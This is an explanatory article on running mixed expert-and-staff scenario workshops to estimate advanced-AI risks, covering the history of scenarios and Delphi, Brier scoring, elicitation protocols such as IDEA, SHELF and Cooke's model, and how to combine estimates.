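# Estimating the Risks of Advanced AI in Scenario Workshops with Experts and Staff

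## What a scenario workshop with risk estimates is

A scenario workshop with risk estimates is a facilitated meeting in which people work through several scenarios, or descriptions of how the future might go, and then estimate the probability of particular harms. In workshops on advanced AI, these are usually large harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, an engineered pathogen, or AI systems that their developers can no longer control. The scenarios are meant to help people think through consequences, not to forecast events, so a group can usefully discuss one that everyone thinks is unlikely.

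Unlike an ordinary expert panel, these workshops bring together specialists, technical and non-technical staff without executive authority, and sometimes outsiders from civil society or other professions. The organisers hope that a mixed group will notice things the specialists miss and so estimate probabilities better. There seems to be no published trial in which a mixed group worked through scenarios, estimated AI risks and later had its estimates scored against events. Researchers have studied these parts separately, so the case for or against the workshops has to rest on that work.

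### From invitation to final number

In an invented example that combines parts of real exercises, a company wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use its next AI model to build a certain type of malware. It invites eight people: two security researchers, a machine-learning engineer, a product manager, a lawyer, the head of customer support, an outside generalist forecaster and someone from a consumer group. Each receives a short packet of background reading. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a workshop that began similarly. Its organisers recruited 14 experts through professional networks, sent them a packet, and had them rate a list of projects independently before talking in small groups. The experts rated the projects' importance but gave no probabilities.

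The facilitator starts the workshop by asking what could go wrong, and this part can be quick. For *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), researchers gathered 45 AI practitioners, including developers, auditors, academics and civil society representatives, in groups of four to seven. Each session lasted 105 minutes. Together the groups produced 244 distinct risks, but again nobody asked how likely any of them were.

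The scenarios come next, and they need enough detail that everyone estimates the same thing. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each risk in each scenario, the experts divided their probability among levels of harm within five years. The difference between an expert's two answers for a risk shows how much that expert thinks such efforts would help.

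Then the facilitator asks for a probability, and the question has to be narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a template: if a given task is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to the model could develop this type of malware? A task counts as the hardest if the model solves it more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. Without such a definition, two people who agree about every fact could still give different probabilities. Participants answer privately, then discuss and revise their answers, and the organiser combines the revised figures.

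Suppose the eight first answers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40%. In the discussion, the head of customer support explains how quickly users get around the company's safeguards, which the security researchers had not considered. A researcher replies that this is the easy part, and that most groups would fail at testing and maintaining the malware. The revised answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30%. Their median is 5.5% and their mean 9.4%, so the final number depends on how the organiser combines them. The organiser must also decide whether the report to management should mention that the answers ranged from 2% to 30%.

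### Where the ingredients come from

The scenarios, the probability questions and the mixed group have separate histories, and the people who developed them wanted different things.

Scenarios date from the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn was a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's contacts in the film business, suggested calling the stories "scenarios", as Art Kleiner recounts in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell drew on its expertise for their first long-term studies in 1967.

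Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work through the 1970s, had little faith in forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) writes that forecasts work well while the world stays the same and fail when managers need them most. He wanted scenarios to change how managers understood the oil market. One of the 1972 scenarios contains something close to a modern risk estimate. To show how much luck a future of plentiful oil would need, the planners asked Shell's exploration staff about the necessary discoveries. The staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding enough, but only a very small chance that all of them would. (With three independent provinces, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 comes to less than 3%.) The planners named this the "three-miracles" scenario. They used the staff's figure to discredit a comfortable assumption, and did not publish odds for each future.

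So a facilitator who asks for the probability of a harm within a scenario is asking for something that Wack's version of the method did not aim to produce. Modern workshops may also leave out much of the research that went into the original scenarios. Kleiner reports that Napier Collyns, a Shell veteran, complained that the original insights took years of research, while later practice had been reduced to workshops of three or four days. There is also no standard form of the method. *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

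The practice of collecting numbers from a group in rounds also began at RAND. In the early 1950s Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. The panel was already a little mixed, with four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and further rounds narrowed the range to 167 to 360. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so we can't tell whether the experts had converged on it. The study stayed secret for about a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described the procedure openly and gave its purpose as obtaining the most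 reliable consensus of expert opinion. In this procedure, now called the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

The mix of participants has a more political origin. According to *Assessing Technological Innovations* (2022), the US Congress set up the first institution for technology assessment in 1972. This was the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised legislators. From the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology brought lay people into the work, and the practice became known as participatory technology assessment. One Danish format, the scenario workshop, brings together citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts, according to *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark*. Richard Sclove, who describes the movement in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, initiated the first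 American version of a European scenario workshop in 2002. In Germany, Niewöhner, Wiedemann and colleagues came nearer to forecasting in *Participatory prognostics in Germany* (2005), in which citizens spent seven days, with expert support, developing scenarios of biomedicine and the economy in the year 2014.

The main argument for this was the democratic one that people who will live with a technology should have a say in it. That can be a good reason to invite them even if their estimates are no better than the experts'. But a workshop that fully succeeds in giving people a voice may not make its estimates any more accurate.

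### Why AI risk depends on judgement

Analysts can estimate many risks from past records, without a workshop. An insurer can estimate the chance of a flood by counting past floods, and can test a model of flood risk against the same records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, uses this comparison to show what the AI field lacks. The AI catastrophes that concern analysts have not happened, and the near misses that might serve as a substitute are poorly documented. Test results for AI models fill only part of the gap. A benchmark can show that a model is able to write an exploit, but not how often someone will use it to do damage. Analysts use expert judgement to estimate how often such a capability will lead to damage.

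Estimates of the worst outcomes have the least support. People in the field use "P(doom)" for a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or the collapse of civilisation. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, considers it effectively zero. The loose definition may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

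Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no prior data to calibrate on, and that they are prone to bias without an experienced facilitator. The lack of data is one reason to break a catastrophe into steps, since data may exist for some of the steps. For instance, there are records of how often criminals attack hospitals, but none of AI-caused collapse.

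### Scoring probabilities

Suppose the workshop has produced its numbers. To say whether they are any good, one needs a measure, and the usual one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. In the form most people use today, one takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

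Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time. (Brier's own version also counted the gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and states a probability of p can expect a score of 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is lowest when p is 0.2, so they do best by stating what they believe.

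Two forecasters estimate the probabilities of ten events, two of which happen. Forecaster A says 20% for all ten. Two gaps are 0.8 and eight are 0.2, so A's score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. Forecaster B says 50% for four events, including the two that happen, and 0% for the other six. Four gaps are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so B's score is (4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.10.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. One in five of A's 20% events happened, half of B's 50% events did, and none of B's 0% events did. A knows only the overall rate, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that quoting that rate every time will always yield calibrated forecasts. But B can also tell more likely events from less likely ones, an ability called resolution. The Brier score equals a penalty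 for miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how hard the events were to predict, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 here. Neither forecaster is penalized for miscalibration, so the whole difference between their scores comes from resolution, which is zero for A and 0.06 for B.

A third forecaster, C, picks out the same four events as B but says 30% for them and 10% for the rest. C is too timid and scores 0.122, which is still better than A. Anyone who has seen C's track record can read "30%" as 50% and "10%" as zero, and so recover B's forecasts exactly. Zhu and Ebert, who write about verifying weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can fix calibration afterwards but cannot add resolution. For a workshop, this suggests that a participant who knows the subject but gives odd numbers may be more useful than one who gives sensible numbers without knowing it.

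The repair needs a track record, however, which a forecast of a single catastrophe can't provide. If the deadline passes without the malware appearing, the participant who said 2% scores 0.0004 and the one who said 30% scores 0.09, while a participant who said 0% would have scored a perfect 0. These scores would be the same whether the danger was narrowly avoided or never existed. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and with one forecast the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%.

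A longer list of rare disasters helps only a little in judging forecasters. If twenty unrelated catastrophes each had a 5% chance, there would be about a 36% chance that none occurred. At 1% each, that chance would be about 82%. If none occurred, the result would therefore favour the 1% forecaster over the 5% forecaster by only a little more than two to one. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as checking how far a result moves when one input changes. These can expose a fragile estimate but cannot show that a stable one is right. The other approach is to score people on questions that do get answered and assume that their skill carries over to those that don't.

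### Information or noise

The organiser of the invented workshop therefore has answers from 2% to 30% and no outcome to check them against. Including more kinds of people will often widen the range, which may or may not be a benefit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that when risk models built on different assumptions disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. A model's assumptions are written down, so disagreement among people is informative in this way only if they give their reasons, as the head of customer support did. When they do, a wide range of estimates can reflect how little anyone knows, which a narrow range from eight similar specialists would have hidden.

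The range can also be wide because someone misread the question, has never had to tell 1% from 5%, or guessed. Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that a group has at least as much information as any one member, and also at least as much misinformation. He also reports data from students who estimated almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa. When he averaged over questions with a similar spread of answers, the error of the group's median rose steadily with the spread. For individual questions, the correlation was only 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. The errors were also larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, so the students shared biases that agreement among them would not have revealed. If AI risk behaves like almanac questions, which is doubtful, wide spreads across a batch of estimates are a reason to expect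 larger errors on average, but the spread on a single question is a poor guide to the error on that question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that, among the AI experts it surveyed, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. They may have lacked relevant knowledge, in which case their low estimates are noise. Or people who already worry may be the ones who read up on AI safety, in which case the low estimates are a useful correction to a self-selected field. The survey alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Evidence from questions with known answers would help show whether a mixed group's pooled estimate scores better than that of specialists alone, or whether adding non-specialists mostly widens the range.

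## How a session collects and combines estimates

The procedure for collecting a group's estimates partly determines how widely they vary. A good procedure makes people less likely to misread the question or copy their boss's answer. Statisticians and decision analysts have developed several such procedures, called elicitation protocols, mostly for fields such as health care, food safety and conservation, where people often have to make decisions before good data exist.

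### Choosing and preparing the participants

The right group size depends on how much the participants will talk. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) recommends four to eight people for a protocol built around discussion, because a larger group usually talks for longer without adding much knowledge. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) suggests 10 to 20 for the IDEA protocol, in which people estimate privately before and after a discussion. The organiser can split them into several sessions, as long as each has a mix of people.

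Credentials are a weak guide to whom to invite. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that recruited more broadly to estimate future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of coral-eating starfish. Participants were asked to name three people they considered experts and three "novices" who might still have some insight. Seventy-six people took part, in eight randomly assigned groups. A company could use the same method to find staff the organiser would not have thought of.

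Jiang and colleagues also advise recording why people decline. If staff stay away because they fear how a manager will react to a high number, the session's estimates will be too low.

Participants then receive a dossier of evidence. People tend to judge an event more probable when examples come to mind easily, and a dossier also shows them less memorable evidence. But participants can anchor their estimates on the figures in a dossier, so Hemming and colleagues gave past data only where it was public and needed to make the question clear. For a mixed group, a fuller dossier that includes past figures is probably worth the risk, since the specialists will already know them.

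People who rarely work with probabilities also need practice. O'Hagan recounts that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at one protocol failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest a warm-up question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow. In O'Hagan's one-day workshop on long-term illness among people over 85, held for future health planning in England, training and evidence filled the morning, and work on the main estimate started at 14:15. A workshop that also has to build scenarios will have time to estimate only a few numbers in a day.

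### Writing a question that events can answer

The question "How likely is it that criminals will use our model to build malware?" is so vague that two people could disagree later about whether it had happened. A better version would be "If the company releases the model to the public by 30 June 2027, what is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, a national cybersecurity agency will report that a criminal group used the model to build malware that caused at least $10 million of damage?"

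This version contains an event, a threshold, a deadline and a condition. If the company never releases the model, the organiser cancels the question rather than counting it as a "no". The question also specifies who will settle it, so an attack that no agency traces to the model counts as a "no". The probability of the harm is therefore higher than the answer to the question, and the report to management should mention this.

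In O'Hagan's workshops, everyone has to agree on the definition before estimating. Jiang and colleagues recommend that two independent specialists review the wording. For a mixed group, it would make sense to try the question on a non-specialist as well, since specialists may fill a gap in the wording without noticing.

### The first estimates

Each participant now answers alone. When the question concerns a quantity, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals next year, the IDEA protocol uses four steps. Participants give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate. Finally, they state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between their bounds. A participant might answer 40, 200 and 90, with 70% confidence.

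Participants give their bounds first so that they consider the whole range before they settle on a number. As a check, O'Hagan has them imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their range. If they would not suspect a mistake, the range is too narrow.

In the fourth step, people choose the confidence level for their interval themselves, because they have trouble producing an interval at a level someone else has chosen. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a 22-mile drive to Heathrow airport might take on a Friday evening. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. This was a single small sample, but it suggests people hear both phrases as "very likely". Since people may choose different levels, the analyst has to convert the intervals to a common level before comparing them.

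For the probability of a single event there are only three steps: lowest, highest and best. The meaning of the bounds is less clear in this case. If someone says 5%, with a range from 1% to 15%, no later event can show that the "true" probability was outside the range. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, accept that the bounds lack a clear definition here. The usual defence is that setting them makes people think harder about the best estimate, though Hanea and colleagues say this needs more research.

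### Discussion, rank and the second estimate

The facilitator shows everyone's estimates on one chart, without names, and asks why they differ. Some differences disappear at once because people had understood the question differently. For the rest, the facilitator asks for reasons, and Hanea and colleagues have the group "consider the opposite" by giving reasons why the event might or might not happen. O'Hagan advises facilitators to let the discussion run while it produces new ideas, draw in the quiet people and cut short the talkative ones. He also reminds them that an argument isn't twice as strong because two people make it. Jiang and colleagues found 15 minutes enough to discuss two quantities, while O'Hagan has known discussions to take hours.

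During discussion, junior people may also defer to a senior colleague, and then the group does not learn what they know. The main defence is anonymity. Hemming and colleagues had participants choose code names, and Jiang and colleagues remove names from the charts so that seniority and reputation do not affect how others see an estimate. This protection is weak among people who work together, because once the head of customer support has explained how users get around the safeguards, everyone can guess which estimate is hers. Her second estimate can still be private, and she is more likely to be frank if the raw answers go to someone outside the company's chain of command.

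The order of speaking matters because the first number people hear can become an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. O'Hagan tested anchoring on about 180 people from his courses. He asked how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and that more than 2 million had. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, on average. A facilitator can reduce the effect by asking for reasons before numbers, calling on junior staff before senior, and never offering a figure as an example.

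O'Hagan takes a stricter approach to deference, advising organisers not to invite anyone who will naturally defer to another participant. He suggests asking a very senior expert with fixed opinions to give them in writing. In a company, following his advice on invitations literally would exclude either the managers or much of the staff. The organiser could instead hold separate sessions for managers and their staff, and share each group's reasons anonymously with the other before the second estimates. But the two groups then couldn't question each other, and a manager may be the only person who knows that a new safeguard is coming.

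After the discussion, everyone should estimate again in private before leaving the room. In an OECD project to measure what AI can do, Baret, Révai and colleagues asked AI experts to rate AI systems in a survey and then discuss the results online. During the discussion, the experts often explained how they would change their ratings, but when the organisers invited them to return to the survey and do so, none did.

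### What four protocols do with disagreement

The protocols differ most in what happens if people still disagree. The comparison below relies largely on *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a report on methods for health care decisions.

| Protocol | Contact between participants | Final figure | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
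| Delphi | Summaries of the group's answers | An agreed answer, or an average after the last round | Organisers expect more rounds to reduce it |
| IDEA | Usually a facilitated discussion | Average of the private second estimates | Stays visible in the individual estimates |
| SHELF | Facilitated discussion | The group's view of what an impartial observer would believe | The group argues it out |
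| Cooke's classical model | None needed | Average weighted by test results | People who do badly on the test lose influence |

In the Delphi method, organisers repeat the rounds in the hope that the answers will converge, but there is no standard threshold for consensus. Soares and colleagues report definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. In the European Food Safety Authority's version, organisers avoid this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final answers. Convergence can also be misleading, since people may move towards the group's answer only because others hold it.

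Organisers who use IDEA do not try to produce agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in biotechnology. Its discussion was intended to clear up ambiguous wording, and the scores were anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), people first estimate privately and then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. *Dietary reference values for sodium* calls this "the reasonable judgement of an impartial expert". Participants can keep their own views. Imagining this observer helps with a question O'Hagan raises about group estimates, which is whose probability they represent. If half a group says 2% and the other half says 30%, the average of 16% may be something that nobody believes. The observer is imaginary too, but the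 group is describing a belief that someone could hold.

The observer is also useful for a mixed group, because participants can decide to give the security researchers more weight on how hard the malware is to write, and the head of customer support more weight on how users behave. However, they have to make that judgement in front of one another, so SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator. Soares and colleagues also warn that seeking consensus can make the final answer look more certain than it should.

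Roger Cooke's classical model leaves much less to the group. Participants answer the real questions along with test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). For each quantity, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If someone's ranges really are 90% ranges, there is a 7% chance that the truth will fall outside them on three or more of ten test questions. The chance is about 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more.

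The accuracy score is a probability of this kind. The analyst multiplies it by a score for how narrow a person's ranges are, and uses the product as that person's weight. Accuracy scores vary far more than narrowness scores, so nobody can make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow. Anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions can remove most of a panel. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 test questions and only two received any weight. Weighting all nine equally gave similar middle estimates but made the 90% ranges 34% wider on average. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that a single expert received all the weight in 13 of them under one version of the method, and in 15 under another. This often happened because adding a second expert did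 not improve on the best one.

A test has some appeal in a company, since the research director and the head of customer support would take the same one. But whoever writes the questions has a lot of power over whose opinion counts, because questions about malware would favour the security researchers and questions about user behaviour would favour customer support. General knowledge questions wouldn't solve this. Colson and Cooke note that experts do no better on them than other people, and that the results don't predict how well experts will do in their own field.

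Cooke's method also fits quantities better than single events. With a quantity, the analyst can see where the true value fell in a person's range, but with a single event, the analyst learns much less about whether 5% was a good estimate. Hanea and colleagues say that reliable weights for event probabilities need far more test questions, which organisers often leave out to avoid exhausting people. The researchers tried other ways of weighting estimates, such as giving more weight to people who offered more reasons or were more open to changing their minds.

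Averaging participants' probabilities for an event hides how much they disagreed. For example, 2% and 30% average to 16%, and so do 15% and 17%. When participants instead give a full range of possible values for a quantity, the analyst can combine the ranges so that disagreement makes the result wider.

Even with quantities, a careless average can hide disagreement. One option in IDEA is to average everyone's lower bounds and everyone's upper bounds. If one person expects 10 to 30 attacks and another expects 300 to 400, this gives a range of 155 to 215, which both would reject. Combining their full distributions would instead show two peaks.

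### Where scenarios come in

Many organisers present the scenarios before the first estimate, so that everyone starts with the same possibilities in mind. But a vivid story about an AI-assisted attack makes such an attack easy to imagine, and people may judge it more probable for that reason alone. Without an estimate made beforehand, the organiser can't tell whether this has happened.

Presenting the scenarios between the two rounds solves part of that problem, since the first round then shows what people thought beforehand. But the discussion also takes place between the rounds, so either the scenarios or the discussion could have changed the estimates. An organiser who wants to separate the two effects needs to collect estimates three times, at the start, after the scenarios and after the discussion.

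Scenarios can also serve as conditions. Participants say how likely each scenario is, and then how likely the harm would be if that scenario came true. The law of total probability gives the rule for combining the answers. One multiplies the probability of each scenario by the probability of the harm within it, and adds up the results:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm if A) + P(B) × P(harm if B) + P(C) × P(harm if C)

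Suppose one participant in the invented workshop considers three scenarios for the company's model. In the first, the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leak, so anyone can run it without safeguards. In the second, the weights stay secure, but users find a reliable way around the safeguards. In the third, neither happens.

| Scenario | Probability of scenario | Probability of harm if it happens | Contribution |
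|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leak | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| No leak, but users get around the safeguards | 35% | 7% | 2.45% |
| Neither | 55% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.0% |

The participant should see the 6% and compare it with their direct answer to the whole question. If that answer was 20%, they should reconsider at least one of their numbers.

The rule works only if exactly one of the scenarios must happen. Suppose the organiser shortens the second one to "users get around the safeguards". It now includes cases in which the weights leak too. If those cases have a 5% chance, the scenario's probability rises to 40%. If the harm is still 30% likely in them, its probability within the scenario rises to just under 10%. The total becomes 7.5%, because the calculation counts the same cases twice. The scenario probabilities now add up to 105%, which is a warning sign. Scaling them down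 to 100% would hide the problem without correcting most of the error.

Leaving out a scenario can make the total too low or too high. Without the "neither" scenario, the total is 5.45%, which is too low. If the organiser instead scales up the probabilities of the other two scenarios so that they add up to 100%, the total becomes 12.1%, twice the right answer.

A workshop can cover scenarios missing from its list by adding one called "anything else", but people tend to give such a category too low a probability. O'Hagan describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories of reasons, and the other saw the first three of these and a fourth called "All other problems". The second group gave the three named reasons higher probabilities, which left less for all the other problems. A workshop should therefore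 discuss what "anything else" might contain before asking how likely it is.

Vivid, detailed stories rarely make good conditions for estimates. A story in which a named gang attacks a hospital in March is easy to picture, but the chance that it happens exactly like that is close to zero, and a hundred such stories would still leave out most of what could happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses representative combinations of attacker, target and method of attack, since no one can model every scenario. That is a sensible way to decide what to study, but adding up the risks of the chosen scenarios does not give the total risk.

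The organiser also has to decide whether to combine each person's answers before averaging across the group, or to average the group's answers to each part and then combine them. The results can differ. Suppose one participant gives a scenario a 10% chance and the harm within it a 10% chance, so that the scenario contributes 1% to the total. Another answers 50% to both, for a contribution of 25%. The average contribution is 13%, but averaging the parts first gives 30% for each and a contribution of only 9%. Combining each person's answers first keeps their reasoning intact, while averaging the parts first makes more sense when different people know about different parts, for example if the lawyer can judge whether the company will release the model and only the security researchers can judge what would follow.

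### Turning many estimates into one

If six participants end with estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the mean is 14.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 7%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p is equivalent to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 20% becomes 0.25. The sixth root of the product of the six odds, converted back into a probability, is 5.9%.

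All three are reasonable averages, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. They react very differently when one person changes an answer:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | 14.3% | 7% | 5.9% |
| Lowest falls from 0.5% to 0.01% | 14.2% | 7% | 3.1% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.9% | 7% | 8.3% |

The mean makes sense if each participant has a different account of how the world works and the organiser thinks each account is equally likely to be right. Taking the mean then applies the law of total probability again, with the six accounts in place of the scenarios. However, high answers dominate the mean. The person who said 50% contributes 8.3 of the 14.3 percentage points, and some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

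The median is safer if the organiser suspects that someone misunderstood the question or is exaggerating to influence the result. But it doesn't reflect how far the extreme answers are from the rest, even if one of them comes from the only person who knows about a serious weakness. This is a drawback if the organiser invited unusual people because they might know something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the difference between 0.01% and 0.5%, so it suits people who can tell such small probabilities apart. Many participants in a mixed group can't. A single answer of 0% also makes the result 0%, whatever everyone else said. However, the method handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the group's odds double too. The arithmetic mean would rise from 14.3% to only 21.5%, whereas doubling its odds would give 24.9%.

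O'Hagan cites a result by the statistician Simon French that no fixed rule for combining estimates can meet two reasonable consistency requirements at once. The organiser has to choose a rule, and should do so before seeing the estimates. Otherwise a manager who wants a low number can always find a respectable reason to use the rule that gives the lowest average. Jiang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering the plan for an elicitation in advance, and a company could do the same with its averaging rule.

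The report should also include all six estimates. Suppose the company won't release a model if the risk is above 10%. Of the three averages, only the mean is over that limit, so the decision depends on which average the company uses. The list also shows that three people said 4% or less and three said 10% or more, with nobody in between. The two groups may disagree about one thing, such as whether the safeguards will hold, which the company could investigate before it decides.

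Readers need the reasons as well as the numbers. The standard SHELF forms record participants' names, expertise and conflicts of interest separately from the discussion, so readers learn what people said but not who said it. The organiser should also keep the first-round estimates, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed people's estimates.

In a small company, even a job title beside an estimate can reveal who made it. But without labels, nobody can later check whether the non-specialists made the group more accurate or only widened the range. An outside researcher could keep the labelled estimates confidential until the deadline passes, and then score them.

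## What theory says about adding different viewpoints

Researchers can work out what must be true of people's errors for a mixed group to make more accurate estimates than a panel of specialists, even before anyone can score a workshop's estimates. The results in this section come mostly from mathematics and computer simulations, and they rely on stated assumptions that real workshops may not meet.

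### The group's error and the spread of its answers

Suppose several people estimate a percentage that will later become known, such as the share of a company's customers that will report an AI-assisted attack next year. Let s be one person's estimate, c the average of all the estimates and t the true value. The person's error is the sum of two gaps:

s − t = (s − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

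(s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because people's gaps from their own average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

(c − t)² = average of (s − t)² − average of (s − c)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Page (2007) calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference*. It is also well known in machine learning, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

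Page's example uses seven analysts who predicted the order of the first 12 players in the 2005 draft of the NFL, the American football league. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the error of their combined prediction was 34.4. The best single analyst scored 75. Page notes that a crowd won't always beat its best member like this, but that it will always beat its average member. (If everyone gives the same answer, it only ties.)

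The guarantee applies to the mean, but the median can have a larger squared error than the members do on average. If two people say 0 and a third correctly says 10, the median's squared error is 100, while the average individual squared error is about 67.

So averaging beats picking one participant at random. But the organiser of a workshop is usually choosing between a panel of specialists and a larger, mixed group, and the theorem does not settle that choice. Suppose the true value is 25%, and two experts say 30% and 40%. A newcomer then joins them:

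| Group | Average individual squared error | Variance of estimates | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts (30, 40) | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| With a newcomer who says 5 | 217 | 217 | 0 |
| With a newcomer who says 65 | 617 | 217 | 400 |

Both newcomers add the same amount of variance, but one makes the group's answer exactly right and the other quadruples its squared error. Their answers are equally far from the experts' average of 35%, so the organiser couldn't have picked the helpful one by looking for the more unusual answer. The helpful newcomer is also less accurate than either expert, so a rule of inviting only the most accurate people would have excluded them.

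Adding diversity to a group doesn't necessarily reduce its error, though *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read the theorem as proof that it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) explains that the two terms on the right, average individual error and variance, depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. Because the group's squared error can't be negative, the variance can never exceed the average individual error. A group can therefore keep adding variance only if its members' average error keeps growing too.

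Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page blamed the "madness of crowds" on like-minded people who are all wrong. A diverse crowd can also be badly wrong, like the group in the last row of the table. Romaniega acknowledges that Page is more careful in a later book, where he warns against simply choosing the most diverse group.

### Errors that people share

The theorem describes a single question after the answer is known. To plan a panel, an organiser needs to know how large the error is likely to be, which depends on three things. Bias is how far people's estimates are off on average, in one direction. The standard deviation measures how much an individual's error varies around that bias. The correlation measures how far people's errors go up and down together. If n people have the same bias, variance and pairwise correlation, the expected squared error of their average is:

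bias² + variance × (correlation + (1 − correlation)/n)

As a group grows, averaging its members' estimates reduces the errors they make separately, but not the bias or the errors they share.

If six experts overestimate a risk by 10 percentage points on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error of their average estimate is 100 + 100 × (0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 158. Doubling the panel to 12 similar experts would reduce it only to about 154, and adding more could never bring it below 150.

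Six staff members underestimate by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Each therefore has an expected squared error of 4² + 20² = 416, compared with 200 for an expert. But their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, so the average of their six estimates has an expected squared error of 16 + 400 × (0.1 + 0.9/6) = 116, which is lower than the experts'.

If the staff's errors are independent of the experts', averaging all 12 people's estimates does far better than averaging either group's alone. The biases of +10 and −4 average to +3. The random part of the pooled error has a variance of (58 + 100)/4, or about 40, so the expected squared error is about 3² + 40 = 49.

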